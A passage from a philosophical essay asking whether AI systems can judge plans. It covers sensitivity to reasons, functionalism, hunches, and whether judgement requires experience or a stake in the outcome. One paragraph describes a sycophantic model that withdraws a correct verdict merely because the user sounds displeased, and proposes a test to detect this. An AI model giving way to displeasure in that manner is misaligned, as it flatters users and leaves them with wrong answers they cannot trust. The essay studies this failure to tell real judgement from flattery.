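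The two roles suggest another explanation of E.V.R. He might have used the copy to predict that a partnership would end in regret, while the controlling signal failed to discard the plan. This would explain how someone can sincerely call a plan bad and still carry it out. The case does not confirm Byrnes's theory, because this is only a possible explanation and the theory is itself a simplified hypothesis about the brain.

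Valence alone is too crude to count as judgement of a plan, because a judgement must depend on the plan, and valence can change when only the person's thought about the plan does. Byrnes points out that going to the gym can have positive valence when a person thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and negative valence when the same person thinks of the gym as loud, cold and smelly.

### Thermostats, chess programs and hunches

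A verdict is sensitive to reasons if it changes when a fact that matters changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant facts change. Someone who rejects the plan to carry soup in a bag because the bag will tear should accept it if the bag is strong and lined, whatever its colour.

The best argument for this condition is that it rules out verdicts that are right for the wrong reason. Sonar, for example, correctly advised driving to the car wash, but few people would call this good judgement, because the reason it gave was that walking burns calories.

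A thermostat set to 19 °C has a little of this sensitivity. It switches the heating on when the room cools, and the colour of the wallpaper makes no difference. But it responds only to the temperature at its sensor. A lamp beside the sensor makes it switch off the heating in a cold room, and if someone leaves a window open, it keeps the heating on while the heat escapes.

A chess program responds to far more. Moving one pawn can turn the best move into a blunder, and a good program will then choose a different move. But it is limited by the information it receives. For example, the network trained on Stockfish's scores cannot account for repeated positions. A chess program also would not play more gently against a discouraged child, as a parent would.

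A person with a hunch may be sensitive to reasons without being able to state them. The commander who ordered his crew out of the burning house could not say what was wrong, but if Klein and his colleagues are right about the cues, he would have stayed in a noisier room where the water had its usual effect on the fire. The nurses who recognised infections in newborn babies could not at first explain how they did it. Most people would say that the commander and the nurses judged well, so judgement does not require being able to explain the verdict. A fluent explanation also does not prove that a verdict was sensitive to reasons.

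This condition adds nothing to reliability if the judge is reliable over a wide enough range of plans. Soup in a lined bag is another plan, and such a judge will get both versions right. But no real test covers every plan. Suppose that all the bad plans in a test, and none of the good ones, contained spelling mistakes. A system that rejected misspelled plans would get a perfect score, and it would keep being right for as long as bad plans came with bad spelling. To detect this, a researcher has to change the flaw and the spelling separately. CORE-100 does something similar when it changes a couch to a lamp, and its selectivity score partly measures sensitivity to reasons.

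### Corrections, experience and something to lose

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of, so for them it makes no difference whether a system runs on brain cells or computer chips. On this view, a system judges the soup plan to be bad if it rejects the plan because of the facts that make it bad, withdraws the verdict on learning that it was mistaken about those facts, and applies the same verdict to similar plans, such as carrying stew in an envelope. One argument for this view is that people have no other evidence that their neighbours judge. They call some people good judges after hearing their verdicts and seeing how they respond to new facts.

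On this view, a high score is not enough, because the system must also correct itself at the right times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually withdrew its advice to walk when Jo asked how the car would get washed, as a judge should. But a sycophantic model might also withdraw a correct verdict because the user sounds disappointed. Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of correction by challenging some verdicts with a new fact and others only with displeasure. A model that gave way equally often in both cases would fail the functional test, no matter how often its first answers were right.

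Sutton would add that a deployed model does not change permanently when it turns out to be wrong. But K.C., who could not remember the events of his life, could presumably correct himself in conversation and then forget that he had, and it would be strange to say he never judged anything.

A common objection to the functional view describes a program that only looks up answers in an enormous table, which lists every possible plan and every challenge to it, with the right reply beside each. The program's verdicts and corrections would form a perfect pattern, yet it seems to judge nothing. A functionalist can reply that the system's internal organisation matters too, and that the verdict has to come from parts that stand for the soup, the bag and what happens between them. Nobody could build the table, either, since it would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) even if plans differed in just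 100 yes-or-no facts. A real system that produced the pattern would have to use a more compact method, and researchers could look inside to find out what it was, as they did with the Othello network.

Some people would still say that judgement requires experience, because a system that has never been hurt or disappointed can call an outcome "bad" but cannot grasp what is bad about it. However, people calmly reject plans whose harms they have never felt, as when an engineer turns down a bridge design. A defender can answer that the engineer has known other kinds of pain and loss, and understands a collapse by extension from them. That is plausible, but it requires only that the judge has had such experiences in the past, not that they accompany each verdict. Language models also learned from the writing of people who had such experiences. The real disagreement is over whether a system can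 understand badness from other people's accounts, which error rates cannot settle.

Another rival view holds that judgement requires having something at stake. A person who gets the soup plan wrong loses dinner, while a language model loses nothing, so on this view nothing can be bad from the model's perspective. But people often judge best when they have nothing to gain or lose, which is why courts remove judges who have an interest in the case. Defenders of the view can reply that a good judge still has a stake in getting the answer right, while an indifferent one might as well toss a coin. This reply brings the stake close to Smith's commitment, since he also called judgement dispassionate. If caring about the right answer shows in checking doubtful facts, resisting flattery and withdrawing mistakes, a functionalist can accept it as a condition. If it means more than this, defenders have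 to say what else it involves and how anyone could tell that another person has it.

The functional view seems the most useful of these for deciding whether a system judges plans, because researchers can use it to tell a real judge from a lucky or flattering one. Passing such a test would not show that a system feels anything without a functional theory of feeling as well, and someone can accept a functional theory of judgement but reject one of pain. Errors do not show that feeling is absent either, because people with feelings also make them. More than a quarter of the people who answered the car wash question chose to walk.
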